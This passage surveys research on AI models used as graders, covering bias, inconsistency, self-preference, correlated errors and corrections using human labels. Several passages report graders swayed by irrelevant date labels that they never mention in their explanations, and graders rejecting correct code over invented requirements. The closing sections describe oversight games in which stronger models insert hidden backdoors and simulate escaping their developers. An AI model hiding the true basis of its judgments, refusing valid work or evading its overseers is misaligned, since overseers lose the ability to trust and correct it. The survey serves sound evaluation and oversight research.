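People agree much more on other material. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 models with human raters on 1,994 items, each rated by three people. The average kappa between two people was 0.801. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 reached 0.806 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.768, and *Judge's Verdict* classes both as human-like. A kappa of 0.5 would have been poor on these items, so a grader's kappa is hard to interpret without the human kappa for the same items.

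### Agreeing with people and being right

When human raters make mistakes, agreement with them is a misleading measure of a grader's accuracy. Suppose raters pick the correct answer to a hard question 85% of the time. A grader that is always right agrees with them 85% of the time, while one that repeats all their mistakes agrees 100% of the time.

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argue in *JudgeBench* that human ratings are unreliable on difficult material, because raters who can't follow a proof or a program tend to choose the answer that looks more plausible or is longer. Their benchmark therefore uses answer keys instead of human raters. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, math and coding several times each. They kept the questions it got right only some of the time, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. Since the same model wrote both,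 a grader can't identify the right answer by its style. In 2024, many strong models did only slightly better than guessing on the resulting 350 pairs.

Norman and colleagues found that kappas varied much more on these pairs than on MT-Bench, ranging from 0.271 to 0.875. Their third benchmark, RewardBench, has 2,981 pairs, each with a good answer and a rejected one, drawn from earlier collections of chat, safety and reasoning tasks. The table gives some of their results. Its last column shows position bias, which is how far the first answer's share of wins is from one half when the grader sees every pair in both orders.

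| Grader | Released | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Kappa, RewardBench | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.451 | 0.309 | 0.745 | 0.045 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2024 | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 | 0.057 |
| GPT-4.1 | Apr 2025 | 0.451 | 0.487 | 0.809 | 0.053 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Apr 2025 | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.616 | 0.192 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 | 0.004 |
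| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 | 0.038 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 | 0.083 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Mar 2026 | 0.430 | 0.715 | 0.834 | 0.020 |

OpenAI's graders improved much more on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. In the two years from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, their kappa with human preferences on MT-Bench barely rose, from 0.451 to 0.457, while their kappa on JudgeBench nearly doubled, from 0.309 to 0.606. Part of the JudgeBench increase may come from Tan and colleagues' choice of questions on which GPT-4o was unreliable. But Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which didn't write the JudgeBench answers as GPT-4o did, scored slightly lower than GPT-4o on JudgeBench and slightly higher on MT-Bench.

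Claude Opus 4.6, among the best graders, picked the right answer in 95.6% of the JudgeBench pairs. Norman and colleagues turned off or sharply limited step-by-step reasoning in several other models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to make the comparison fair, so those models might do better in normal use. But the pairs have been public since 2024, and newer models may have learned some of the answers in training.

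A grader's rank on one benchmark was a poor guide to its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B was fifth on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to fifth. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were in the top four on all three benchmarks. Some of this movement is noise, because adjacent models on MT-Bench were only 0.007 apart on average. But a developer who chose Llama 3.3 70B for its MT-Bench result would get a grader that picked the right answer on JudgeBench 66% of the time, when random guessing would get 50%.

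### Order, length and other distractions

Graders also respond to factors unrelated to quality, the best studied of which is the order of the answers. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues showed graders pairs of very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for only 65% of the pairs, and Anthropic's first Claude model did so for 24%.

Position bias varies greatly among newer graders. If a grader sees every pair in both orders and chooses only by quality, the first answer wins exactly half the time. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the first answer's share of wins was within 0.002 of one half. For Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, it was off by 0.192, so one position won about 69% of the time. Newer models aren't always less biased, as GPT-5.4 had a larger position bias than GPT-4o. A grader with little position bias can still reverse many verdicts when the order changes, because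 reversals that favor the first answer offset those that favor the second. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a position bias of 0.004, but its verdict differed between the two orders for 9.5% of the MT-Bench pairs.

Most graders were more sensitive to the order of the answers when the questions were harder. On average, swapping the answers changed the verdict for 10% of the pairs on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench, but for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the rate fell from about 4% to 2%. The standard remedy is to ask in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie. This keeps either answer from gaining an advantage from its position, but it doubles the number of grading calls, and a grader that relies heavily on position will return many ties.

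Some earlier AI graders were strongly biased toward longer answers. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list and padded them with a reworded copy of the same list. GPT-3.5 and the first Claude preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. Among the 21 graders that Norman and colleagues tested, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was never above about 0.01. This is encouraging but weaker evidence than the padding test, because it doesn't hold quality constant. If the longer answers happened to be slightly worse, a grader that favored length could still show no correlation.

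A better test changes only one feature of an answer. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes software for this, built at RAND, a US research organization. The software changes an answer's spacing, wording or length and checks whether the grade stays the same. It also rewrites answers to break the rubric, which should change the grade. None of the four graders tested was reliable on all four benchmarks. On three of the benchmarks, the graders' average scores were lowest for layout changes, such as extra blank lines or indentation, and higher for paraphrases.

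They also edited records of AI agents at work so that the agent either broke a rule or followed it. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of the 16 violations and passed 15 of the 16 good records, while Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 14 violations but passed only 12 good records. Each test had only 10 to 16 items, so a single item shifts a score by 6 to 10 percentage points. That makes the tests too small to rank the graders, though they can reveal a weakness. Some of the failures were also minor. On student essays scored from 1 to 6, any grade that didn't match exactly counted as wrong, but GPT-4o's grades were off by only 0.23 points on average.

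In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested whether irrelevant labels in the prompt change which text a model prefers. They added invented details about each text's date or author to 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative texts. GPT-4o chose the first explanation 30 percentage points more often when it was labeled 2025 and the second 1950 than when the labels were swapped. On creative writing, the difference was 16 points for GPT-4o and 71 for Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024. Graders also favored texts attributed to experts or educated people.

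A date can matter when judging a factual explanation, since one from 1950 may be out of date, but it is harder to defend as a reason to prefer one story to another. It is more worrying that GPT-4o and most of the other graders never mentioned the dates when they explained their choices. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B mentioned them in 57% of its explanations on the factual questions, but they still changed its verdicts. A person who checks a grade by reading the grader's explanation would therefore usually miss this kind of bias. All six graders in the experiment were older models, and newer ones may behave differently.

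### Repeating the question and changing the scale

A grader may also give different verdicts when it repeats the same comparison. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts on a task differed from its majority verdict. Yagubyan had deliberately chosen answers of similar quality. Most of the inconsistency came from about half the tasks, and in the other half only 3% of verdicts differed from the majority.

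Randomness in the grader explains only part of this inconsistency. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so a grader that consistently preferred one position would also pick different answers across trials. GPT-4o-mini favored the answer labeled A in 21 of the 29 tasks, but it had written those answers, so the cause could be self-preference rather than position.

Much of the rest comes from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At temperature 0 the model should always choose the most likely word, and the share of minority verdicts fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. It didn't reach zero, probably because of rounding differences when the provider's computers process requests in batches. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports the same problem in a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which compared 50 pairs of answers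 ten times each at temperature 0. Its verdict varied for ten of the pairs, but the overall winner was the same in every run.

This kind of noise does the most harm when a grader chooses between two good answers, because its verdicts are least certain when the choice is close. Repeating the question helps, with diminishing returns. In Yagubyan's data, a single verdict matched the majority of 50 verdicts about 87% of the time. Three repetitions raised this to 90%, and eleven raised it to 95%.

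However, running a grader repeatedly only reveals its usual verdict, which may be wrong. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable grader that Norman and colleagues tested, but it also had the largest position bias and one of the lowest kappas on JudgeBench. Repetition also can't show whether a verdict depends on the prompt's wording. When Yagubyan tried a second prompt with the same meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

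Agreement also varies with the grading scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models rate 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, then compared the average human score with the average model score. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls if one set is consistently higher. It was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. Everyone could give fractional scores, so the longer scales didn't allow finer distinctions.

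Agreement between AI and human grades depended more on the task than on the scale. On the 0–5 scale, it was 0.905 for judging how similar two sentences are, but only 0.582 for the quality of summaries and 0.517 for the quality of MT-Bench answers. For MT-Bench, the 0–10 scale gave the highest agreement of the three. Li and colleagues used only 25 items per task, so the figures are rough, but the gap between judging similarity and judging quality is large. On MT-Bench, the six models also agreed with each other much less than the 12 people did. The overall figure of 0.853 therefore overstates how well AI grades match human ones on open-ended work.

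### Grading professional work

AI grades of professional work should be compared with grades from practitioners. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests models on 5,000 health conversations, using rubrics written by 262 physicians. GPT-4.1 decides whether an answer meets each criterion. When OpenAI compared its decisions with those of physicians, GPT-4.1 did better than the average physician in five of the seven areas the test covers.

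OpenAI also built a grader to do the experts' job in GDPval. The grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Its task was harder than that of the HealthBench grader, which answers one yes-or-no question at a time. The GDPval grader had to compare whole reports, spreadsheets or presentations and decide which was better.

Neither result shows that the graders are right where practitioners disagree. If two experts disagree on 29% of comparisons, a grader's agreement with them can't establish which of two strong models does better work when the difference is subtle.

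### Using human labels to correct a grader

A biased grader can still give a good estimate of a model's accuracy if its error rates are known. If $m$ is the share of all answers that the grader passes, and $t$ and $f$ are again the shares of right and wrong answers it passes, solving the earlier formula $m=pt+(1-p)f$ for the accuracy $p$ gives

$$\hat p=\frac{m-f}{t-f}$$

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. To apply it to an AI grader, people label a sample of answers as right or wrong, then estimate $t$ and $f$ by comparing their labels with the grader's verdicts. The lenient grader from the filtering example has $t=0.96$ and $f=0.75$, so a score of 79.2% corresponds to a true accuracy of (0.792 − 0.75)/(0.96 − 0.75) = 20%.

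Dividing by $t-f$ magnifies any error in the estimated rates, so the correction works best for graders that are already accurate. If the lenient grader's $f$ were estimated at 0.73 instead of 0.75, the corrected accuracy would be 27%. The same two-point error for the strict grader, whose $f$ is 0.10, would shift the result by less than two points. Reducing the typical error in the lenient grader's $f$ to two points would require about 470 human-labeled wrong answers.

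The grader's pass rates for right and wrong answers, $t$ and $f$, can be measured once and reused for every model only if the grader errs at the same rates on all of them. In an invented example, model A is right 60% of the time and model B 55%. The grader passes 90% of the right answers from both, but it passes 20% of A's wrong answers and 40% of B's, because B's mistakes are more plausible. The raw scores are 62% for A and 67.5% for B, so B appears to lead by 5.5 points even though it is the worse model. Correcting both scores with the rates measured on A gives 60% and 67.9%, which widens the false lead to 7.9 points. Correcting B's score with its own rates gives the true 55%.

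*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows with real models that AI grades can rank two models in the wrong order, and that a statistical correction can widen the error. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. Raw grades from Mistral Large put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and applying the same correction to both models put it 33 points behind. With another grader, Gemma was 11.5 points behind before the correction and 21.8 after it. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in both cases, so a researcher following the usual rules would have confidently concluded that Qwen was more accurate.

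Measuring $t-f$ separately for each model can reveal some cases where a shared correction would be unreliable. With Mistral Large as the grader, $t-f$ was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, so the grader could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. But a shared correction can also mislead when the $t-f$ values are similar. On math questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in $t-f$ was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

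Separate human labels for each model worked better. Fiedler used them in a refined version of the correction that Dorner and colleagues analyzed. The refined version relies less on a grader the less accurate it is. On math, it found almost no difference between the models. On biology, it correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, estimating it at about 14 or 15 points. A developer who wants dependable scores on open-ended work therefore needs some new human labels for every new model, even after people have validated the grader.

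Better statistical methods can somewhat reduce the number of human labels needed. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar et al., 2026) estimates a model's failure rate and the grader's error rates together, keeping the error rates within a range that the human-labeled sample makes plausible. This lowered the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods, and by up to about 30% when answers were also grouped by the grader's confidence. The gains were largest when there were few human labels. If the error comes mainly from having too few labels, a 30% reduction is equivalent to having roughly 40% more of them.

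All of these corrections treat the human labels as correct. If the human labelers miss a flaw in a proof, the correction counts the proof as sound, even if the AI grader caught the flaw.

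## Whether AI graders catch mistakes

A more direct test is to give a grader work whose errors people have already found. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) did this at the National University of Singapore in *Beyond Consensus*, using feedback on programming homework.

Fourteen models wrote comments on the mistakes in 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. Each model then graded the comments from all 14, marking every comment as valid or invalid. Experts checked the comments from six of the models, spending about 200 hours on five of those sets. A comment was invalid if it suggested a wrong correction or described code that the student hadn't written.

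Most graders accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but caught less than 25% of the invalid ones. Jain and colleagues call this an agreeableness bias. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 graders. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but accepted the smallest share of valid ones, 83.8%.

Overall accuracy hides this weakness because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. The table shows how three graders would judge 1,000 comments, 925 valid and 75 invalid.

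| Grader | Valid comments accepted | Invalid comments caught | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 925 | 0 | 92.5% |
| Accepts 96% of valid, catches 25% of invalid | 888 | 19 | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 775 | 40 | 81.5% |

The grader that catches no mistakes has the highest accuracy, and the one that catches the most has the lowest. Cohen's kappa is 0 for the grader that accepts everything, but 0.24 and 0.22 for the other two, so it barely separates them. The grader in the middle row has the same acceptance rates as the lenient grader in the earlier filtering example, which raised the share of right answers only from 20% to 24%.

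Jain and colleagues used 14 AI graders to estimate what share of each model's comments was valid. The worst estimate by a single grader was off by 17.6 percentage points. A majority vote of all 14 was off by as much as 14.8 points, largely because nearly 10% of the grades were missing or malformed. Repairing the data reduced that error to 4.8 points. Rejecting a comment whenever four graders objected brought the largest error down to 2.8 points. The most accurate method was a regression that estimated the models' accuracy and the graders' error rates together. With expert labels for five models, its largest error on the sixth was 1.2 points.

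A method can estimate the average accurately and still miss most of the mistakes. The four-vote veto accepted 95.5% of the valid comments but caught only 30.9% of the invalid ones. Out of 1,000 comments, it would wrongly reject about 42 and wrongly accept about 52, and these errors nearly cancel in the average. The regression doesn't identify which comments are wrong. Both methods can help a developer compare models, but neither would keep much bad feedback from students. The regression also assumes that a grader has the same error rates on every model's work, which Fiedler's experiments showed can be false.

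### Graders that reject correct code

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found nearly the opposite problem. They collected more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one, and asked five models to judge, without running the code, whether each program met the task's written description. One prompt asked only for a yes or no. Another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and a corrected program whenever the answer was no.

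The table gives the results for MBPP, the largest of the three task collections. The last column shows how often each model accepted a buggy program when it only had to answer yes or no.

| Grader | Correct code rejected, yes/no only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | Buggy code accepted, yes/no only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% | 3.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% | 6.6% |
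| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% | 10.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% | 3.6% |

Asking for an explanation had mixed effects, but on all three collections, every model rejected more correct code when asked for both an explanation and a fix than when given the yes-or-no prompt. On MBPP, the longest prompt cut the number of buggy programs GPT-4o accepted from 19 to zero but raised the number of correct programs it rejected from 184 to 451.

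Jin and Chen sorted the reasons the models gave for 4,190 wrong rejections. In 48% of cases, the model claimed that the program's logic was faulty, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. In another 14%, the model invented a requirement that wasn't in the description. In 13%, it claimed a nonexistent boundary error, such as using "less than" instead of "at most", and in 12% it misread the description. The models rarely complained about style or speed.

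An AI grader can correctly reject a program but misidentify the bug. When GPT-4o rejected buggy programs from HumanEval, another of the collections, its explanations described the symptom correctly 98% of the time but identified the right kind of bug only 59% of the time. A developer who relied on such an explanation might fix the wrong thing.

Jin and Chen tried to reduce the wrong rejections by running both the original program and the model's proposed fix on a set of tests. If the original passed, they generally overruled the rejection. This cut wrong rejections on MBPP from 69% to 29%, averaged over the five models, but it also let through slightly more buggy code. The method is less useful than these figures suggest because it relies on the benchmark's own tests, and a developer with tests that good has little need for a grader to judge whether the code works.

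### Why one grader is lenient and another harsh

The choice of models can't fully explain why the two studies' results differ, because both tested GPT-4o. In the Singapore study, it accepted at least 83.8% of the valid comments and caught at most 53.5% of the invalid ones. Those limits are the rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which no grader fell below on valid comments or exceeded on invalid ones. On MBPP, with the shortest prompt, GPT-4o accepted only 64% of the correct programs and caught 96% of the buggy ones. Errors were rare in the Singapore study, but that doesn't explain the difference either, because both studies calculated the rates separately for right and wrong work.

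The tasks differed in ways that probably mattered. The Singapore graders knew that the student's program was wrong, so any comment pointing out a mistake was plausible. The invalid comments were also mistakes that capable models had made when asked to help, whereas someone had planted many of the bugs in the code-review test, which may have made them easier to see. On the other hand, Jin and Chen acknowledge that a short task description can allow a stricter reading than the benchmark's tests enforce, so some of the rejections they count as wrong may be defensible.

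The prompts differed too. The Singapore prompt presented the comments as a teaching assistant's work, and its worked example began with a valid comment. Jin and Chen's longest prompt told the model it was a senior engineer specializing in code review and asked it to explain and repair any fault. That request may make a model more likely to find something to repair. Nobody has yet run the two tests with the prompts swapped, so we can only guess how much each difference contributes.

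Other evidence also suggests that leniency depends more on the task than on the model. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient grader on one benchmark, MT-Bench, and one of the harshest on another, MindEval. Stronger models were not consistently stricter.

Which error is worse depends on what the grades are for. A developer who wants to select working programs from a large pool can tolerate losing some good ones. GPT-4o accepts only 3.7% of incorrect programs, so filtering with it would raise the share of correct programs in a pool from 20% to about 81%, if the models' ordinary mistakes were as easy to spot as the bugs in MBPP. But GPT-4o would be terrible at measuring how often a model writes correct programs. A model that wrote only correct programs would score 64%, or 12% if the prompt also asked for a fix.

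A grader may also miss errors because it lacks the material it needs to detect them. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The answering system had retrieved three passages, one of which gave a price range, but it replied that the passages didn't contain enough information. A grader that saw only this cautious reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When given the passages, the same grader caught the error.

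In a larger test, Kumar and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of errors a grader catches and the share of good text it leaves alone. Guessing scores 0.5. Three graders scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The cheapest grader with the source did much better than the most expensive one without it, which cost at least ten times as much. Giving graders only the relevant tenth of the source worked nearly as well as giving them all of it. On news summaries, adding a correct reference summary undid most of the benefit of the source, presumably because the grader penalized good summaries for differing from the reference. So the advice to give graders a reference answer applies best to questions with a single right answer.

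Feedback from a poorly informed grader can make a model's work worse. In one of Kumar and colleagues' experiments, a model's answers met 84% of the requirements in a set of instructions. This fell to 70% after the model revised its answers using feedback from a grader that couldn't see the instructions. Telling the model to revise without giving it any feedback instead raised the figure from 84% to 87%.

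AI graders are also weak at noticing when an answer leaves something out. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) compared graders on different kinds of errors and found that overall accuracy didn't predict how well they noticed omissions. On one set of difficult items, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate grader overall, at 89.7%, but not the best at noticing omissions. A developer who needs complete answers should therefore test separately how well a grader notices them.

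### Recognizing a fact without being able to state it

For factual errors, a grader often has no source to consult and has to rely on what it learned in training. But a model can recognize a fact that it can't state. Davidson and colleagues' experiments with invented facts showed that models can confirm a fact after seeing it fewer times than they need to state it. When the researchers then trained the models further on unrelated facts, the ability to state the invented ones collapsed, while the ability to recognize them declined more slowly and leveled off higher. Larger models retained more.

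A language model can help check facts that it often can't recall. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right half the time. When given a proposed score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. Suppose Alice remembers the right score and Bob a wrong one, and the model judges each separately. If its errors are independent, it will accept only Alice's score about 70% of the time, only Bob's about 2% of the time, and both or neither the rest of the time.

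A grader may not do this well when checking another model's work, because the researchers produced the wrong scores by altering correct ones, while a model's own mistakes are more likely to be answers that models find plausible. Davidson and colleagues found a sign of this when they asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 whether a song held a certain rank on the pop charts in a certain week. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the rank a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

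More reasoning before the verdict didn't improve checking overall. It made OpenAI's models more likely to accept statements, whether true or false. The smallest version of GPT 5.4 often declined to answer questions about little-known facts but was less cautious when asked to confirm them. Graders have to run so often that small, cheap models are attractive, but they are risky for checking facts.

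### Do graders favor their own work?

A model grading its own output has a further disadvantage, since whatever misled it while writing may mislead it again. Self-preference is a grader's tendency to favor its own outputs, or those of related models, more than their quality warrants. Quality matters here because a model that ranks its own answers first may be right if it is the best model. *Play Favorites* (2025) warns that comparing a grader's scores for its own answers with its scores for other models' answers can show a false bias when the other models' answers are worse.

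One way around this is to use requirements that a program can check. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* had 12 models grade their own and one another's answers on such requirements, including code tests and rules such as "no commas". The self-preference ratio is how often a grader passed a requirement that its own answer had failed, divided by how often it did so for unrelated models' answers. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the code tests, the ratio was about 20 for GPT-5, 6 for OpenAI's smaller GPT-oss-120B, and 2.2 for Alibaba's small Qwen 3 4B. The other nine models had ratios between 0.8 and 1.8.

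GPT-5's ratio looks worse than it is. GPT-5 was right on 97% of the code tests, so it rarely passed faulty code from other models, and a few errors on its own code could produce a large ratio. On the rules about wording and format, its ratio was only 1.47, which could have been due to chance. In medical conversations, where no program can check the answers, self-preference shifted some models' scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5's shift was about 4 points in its own favor, relative to a panel's verdict.

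These ratios don't reveal whether a grader treats its own answers differently or just makes the same mistake twice. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a test to tell these apart. They took questions on which the grader's own answer was wrong or inferior and a competitor's answer was better, and measured the probability $p_{\text{own}}$ that the grader would choose its own. Then they replaced its answer with another model's answer that also deserved to lose, and measured the probability $p_{\text{other}}$ that the grader would choose that one. The difference is the self-preference:

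$$\text{self-preference}=p_{\text{own}}-p_{\text{other}}$$

If a grader chooses its own wrong answer 40% of the time and another model's wrong answer 38% of the time, most of its apparent self-preference comes from difficulty with the question. This was usually the case. On competition math, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 33% chance of being better and other models' wrong answers a slightly higher chance. Across 37,448 comparisons, controlling for how often graders chose other models' wrong answers removed 89.6% of the apparent self-preference.

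The remaining tenth was unevenly spread. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, Qwen 2.5 72B still favored its own wrong answers by 19 percentage points, and Llama 3.3 70B favored its own by 23. These figures come from only 50 and 58 questions because strong models make few mistakes. Larger models did tend to show more self-preference, though, and asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably reduce it.

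Newer models still favor their own answers when there is no answer key. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (November 2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models did. Even models that the others ranked near the bottom did this. Neither the quality nor the order of the answers explained this bias, and it didn't depend on telling the grader which model wrote each answer.

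The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Roytburg and colleagues' control removed nearly all the self-preference on math but less of it on translation and truthfulness, where quality is more a matter of judgment. The same training shapes how a model writes and how it grades, so its answers tend to have the qualities it grades highly. That could reasonably be called a consistent standard rather than a bias, but a company that uses its own model to compare itself with competitors will get a flattering result either way.

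### Why a panel adds less than its size suggests

Having a different model do the grading, or several, works well as a precaution only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

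Some of this overlap in errors is unsurprising, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest. Errors in the answer key could also contribute, because two models that both give the right answer will then seem to share a mistake. But models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors than others did. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

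*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) examines how similarity between models affects grades. It measures similarity with a variant of Cohen's kappa that keeps the same form but defines chance agreement as how often the two models would agree if they were just as accurate but made their mistakes independently. The score is 0 for independent models and rises as their mistakes become more alike.

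Goel and colleagues had nine AI graders mark free-form answers from other models as right or wrong without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen 2.5 7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. Yet on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model got 41%. Goel and colleagues also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. If that trend continues, AI graders will become more accurate, but a growing share of the mistakes they still miss will be ones that other models miss too.

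Adding graders to a panel helps less when they share mistakes. Suppose each grader passes 20 of 100 wrong answers, and the panel decides by majority. If the graders err independently, a panel of three passes about 10 of the wrong answers and a panel of nine about 2. Now suppose every grader passes the same 10 wrong answers, and each independently passes 10 of the other 90. Each grader still passes 20, but the panel of three now passes about 13 and the panel of nine about 10, and adding more graders can't bring the number below 10.

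Statisticians describe this loss with an effective number of votes. If $k$ graders' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent graders. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine graders had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. By the same formula, even an unlimited number of graders with that correlation would be worth only 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a milder loss, with ten graders worth about 3.5, but choosing models from different families or varying the prompts didn't remove the shared errors.

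Agreement among graders is therefore weak evidence that they are right. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026), three leading models graded the work of 32 others. The graders ranked the 32 models almost identically but agreed much less about individual answers, and least of all about the best ones. The researchers attribute much of the agreement to surface features that all three graders rewarded. Adding a test program or a source document to a panel probably helps more than adding another language model, which is more likely to fail on the same items as the other graders.

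### Can a weaker grader assess a stronger model?

Shared errors are a particular problem when the grader is weaker than the model it grades. Kim and colleagues found that graders without an answer key overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. A grader that gets a question wrong will accept the same wrong answer from a weaker model and mark a stronger model down for the right one. But a lab that grades its newest model with one it already trusts will usually be using a weaker grader.

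An early response was to train models to point out specific flaws, so that whoever makes the final decision has fewer to find. OpenAI built CriticGPT to help people review code that ChatGPT had written. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) reported that reviewers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases where the code had naturally occurring errors. CriticGPT caught more bugs than the contractors whom OpenAI paid to review code, and found hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated as flawless. It also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone, and reported fewer false ones.

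In a debate, two strong models argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or a model, decides between them. Proponents hope that each debater will expose the other's errors, and that the judge will find it easier to follow an argument than to work out the answer. In separate 2024 experiments, Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues found that judges could become more accurate by interacting with a stronger model.

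Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how success changes with the difference in ability. They set up four games between a guard, which tries to catch deception, and an opponent that tries to get past it. In one game the guard judges debates, and in another it looks for a hidden backdoor in a program. The other two were Mafia, a party game about finding a secret enemy, and a simulated attempt by an AI to escape its developers. They rated ability on the Elo scale from chess, where the guard's chance of winning is

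$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

with $E_G$ and $E_H$ the ratings of the guard and the opponent in that game. For each game they worked out how these ratings rise with a model's general ability.

When the opponent's general rating was 400 points higher than the overseer's, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for the escape game. The debate figure is less impressive than it looks beside the others, because guessing would settle a two-sided debate correctly half the time. More encouragingly, better judges did better on most of the debate questions, while better debaters were no more successful at misleading them. In the backdoor game, greater ability helped the opponents more than the guards, mainly because stronger models more often produced a working backdoor, not because their backdoors were harder to spot.

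The percentages take into account the use of a chain of graders, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. A chain makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed, and five steps that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed only 59% of the time. Ordinary grading is easier than these games because most models aren't trying to deceive the grader, so the percentages are closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

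*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debates about code and logic problems that the debaters were always better at than the judge. One model proposed an answer and another criticized it. Judges did better with these debates than when they heard only from the proposer, which they tended to believe. The study's main measure gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge couldn't score well by accepting nearly everything, as most of the Singapore graders did.

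Comparing answers also seems to be easier for a grader than scoring them separately. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used leading models from one half-year to predict the performance of newer ones. Predictions from side-by-side comparisons were clearly better than those from separate scores, and it made little difference which of the three strongest older models did the comparing. These graders were only slightly weaker than the models they assessed, so the result doesn't show how much weaker a grader can be and still make useful comparisons.

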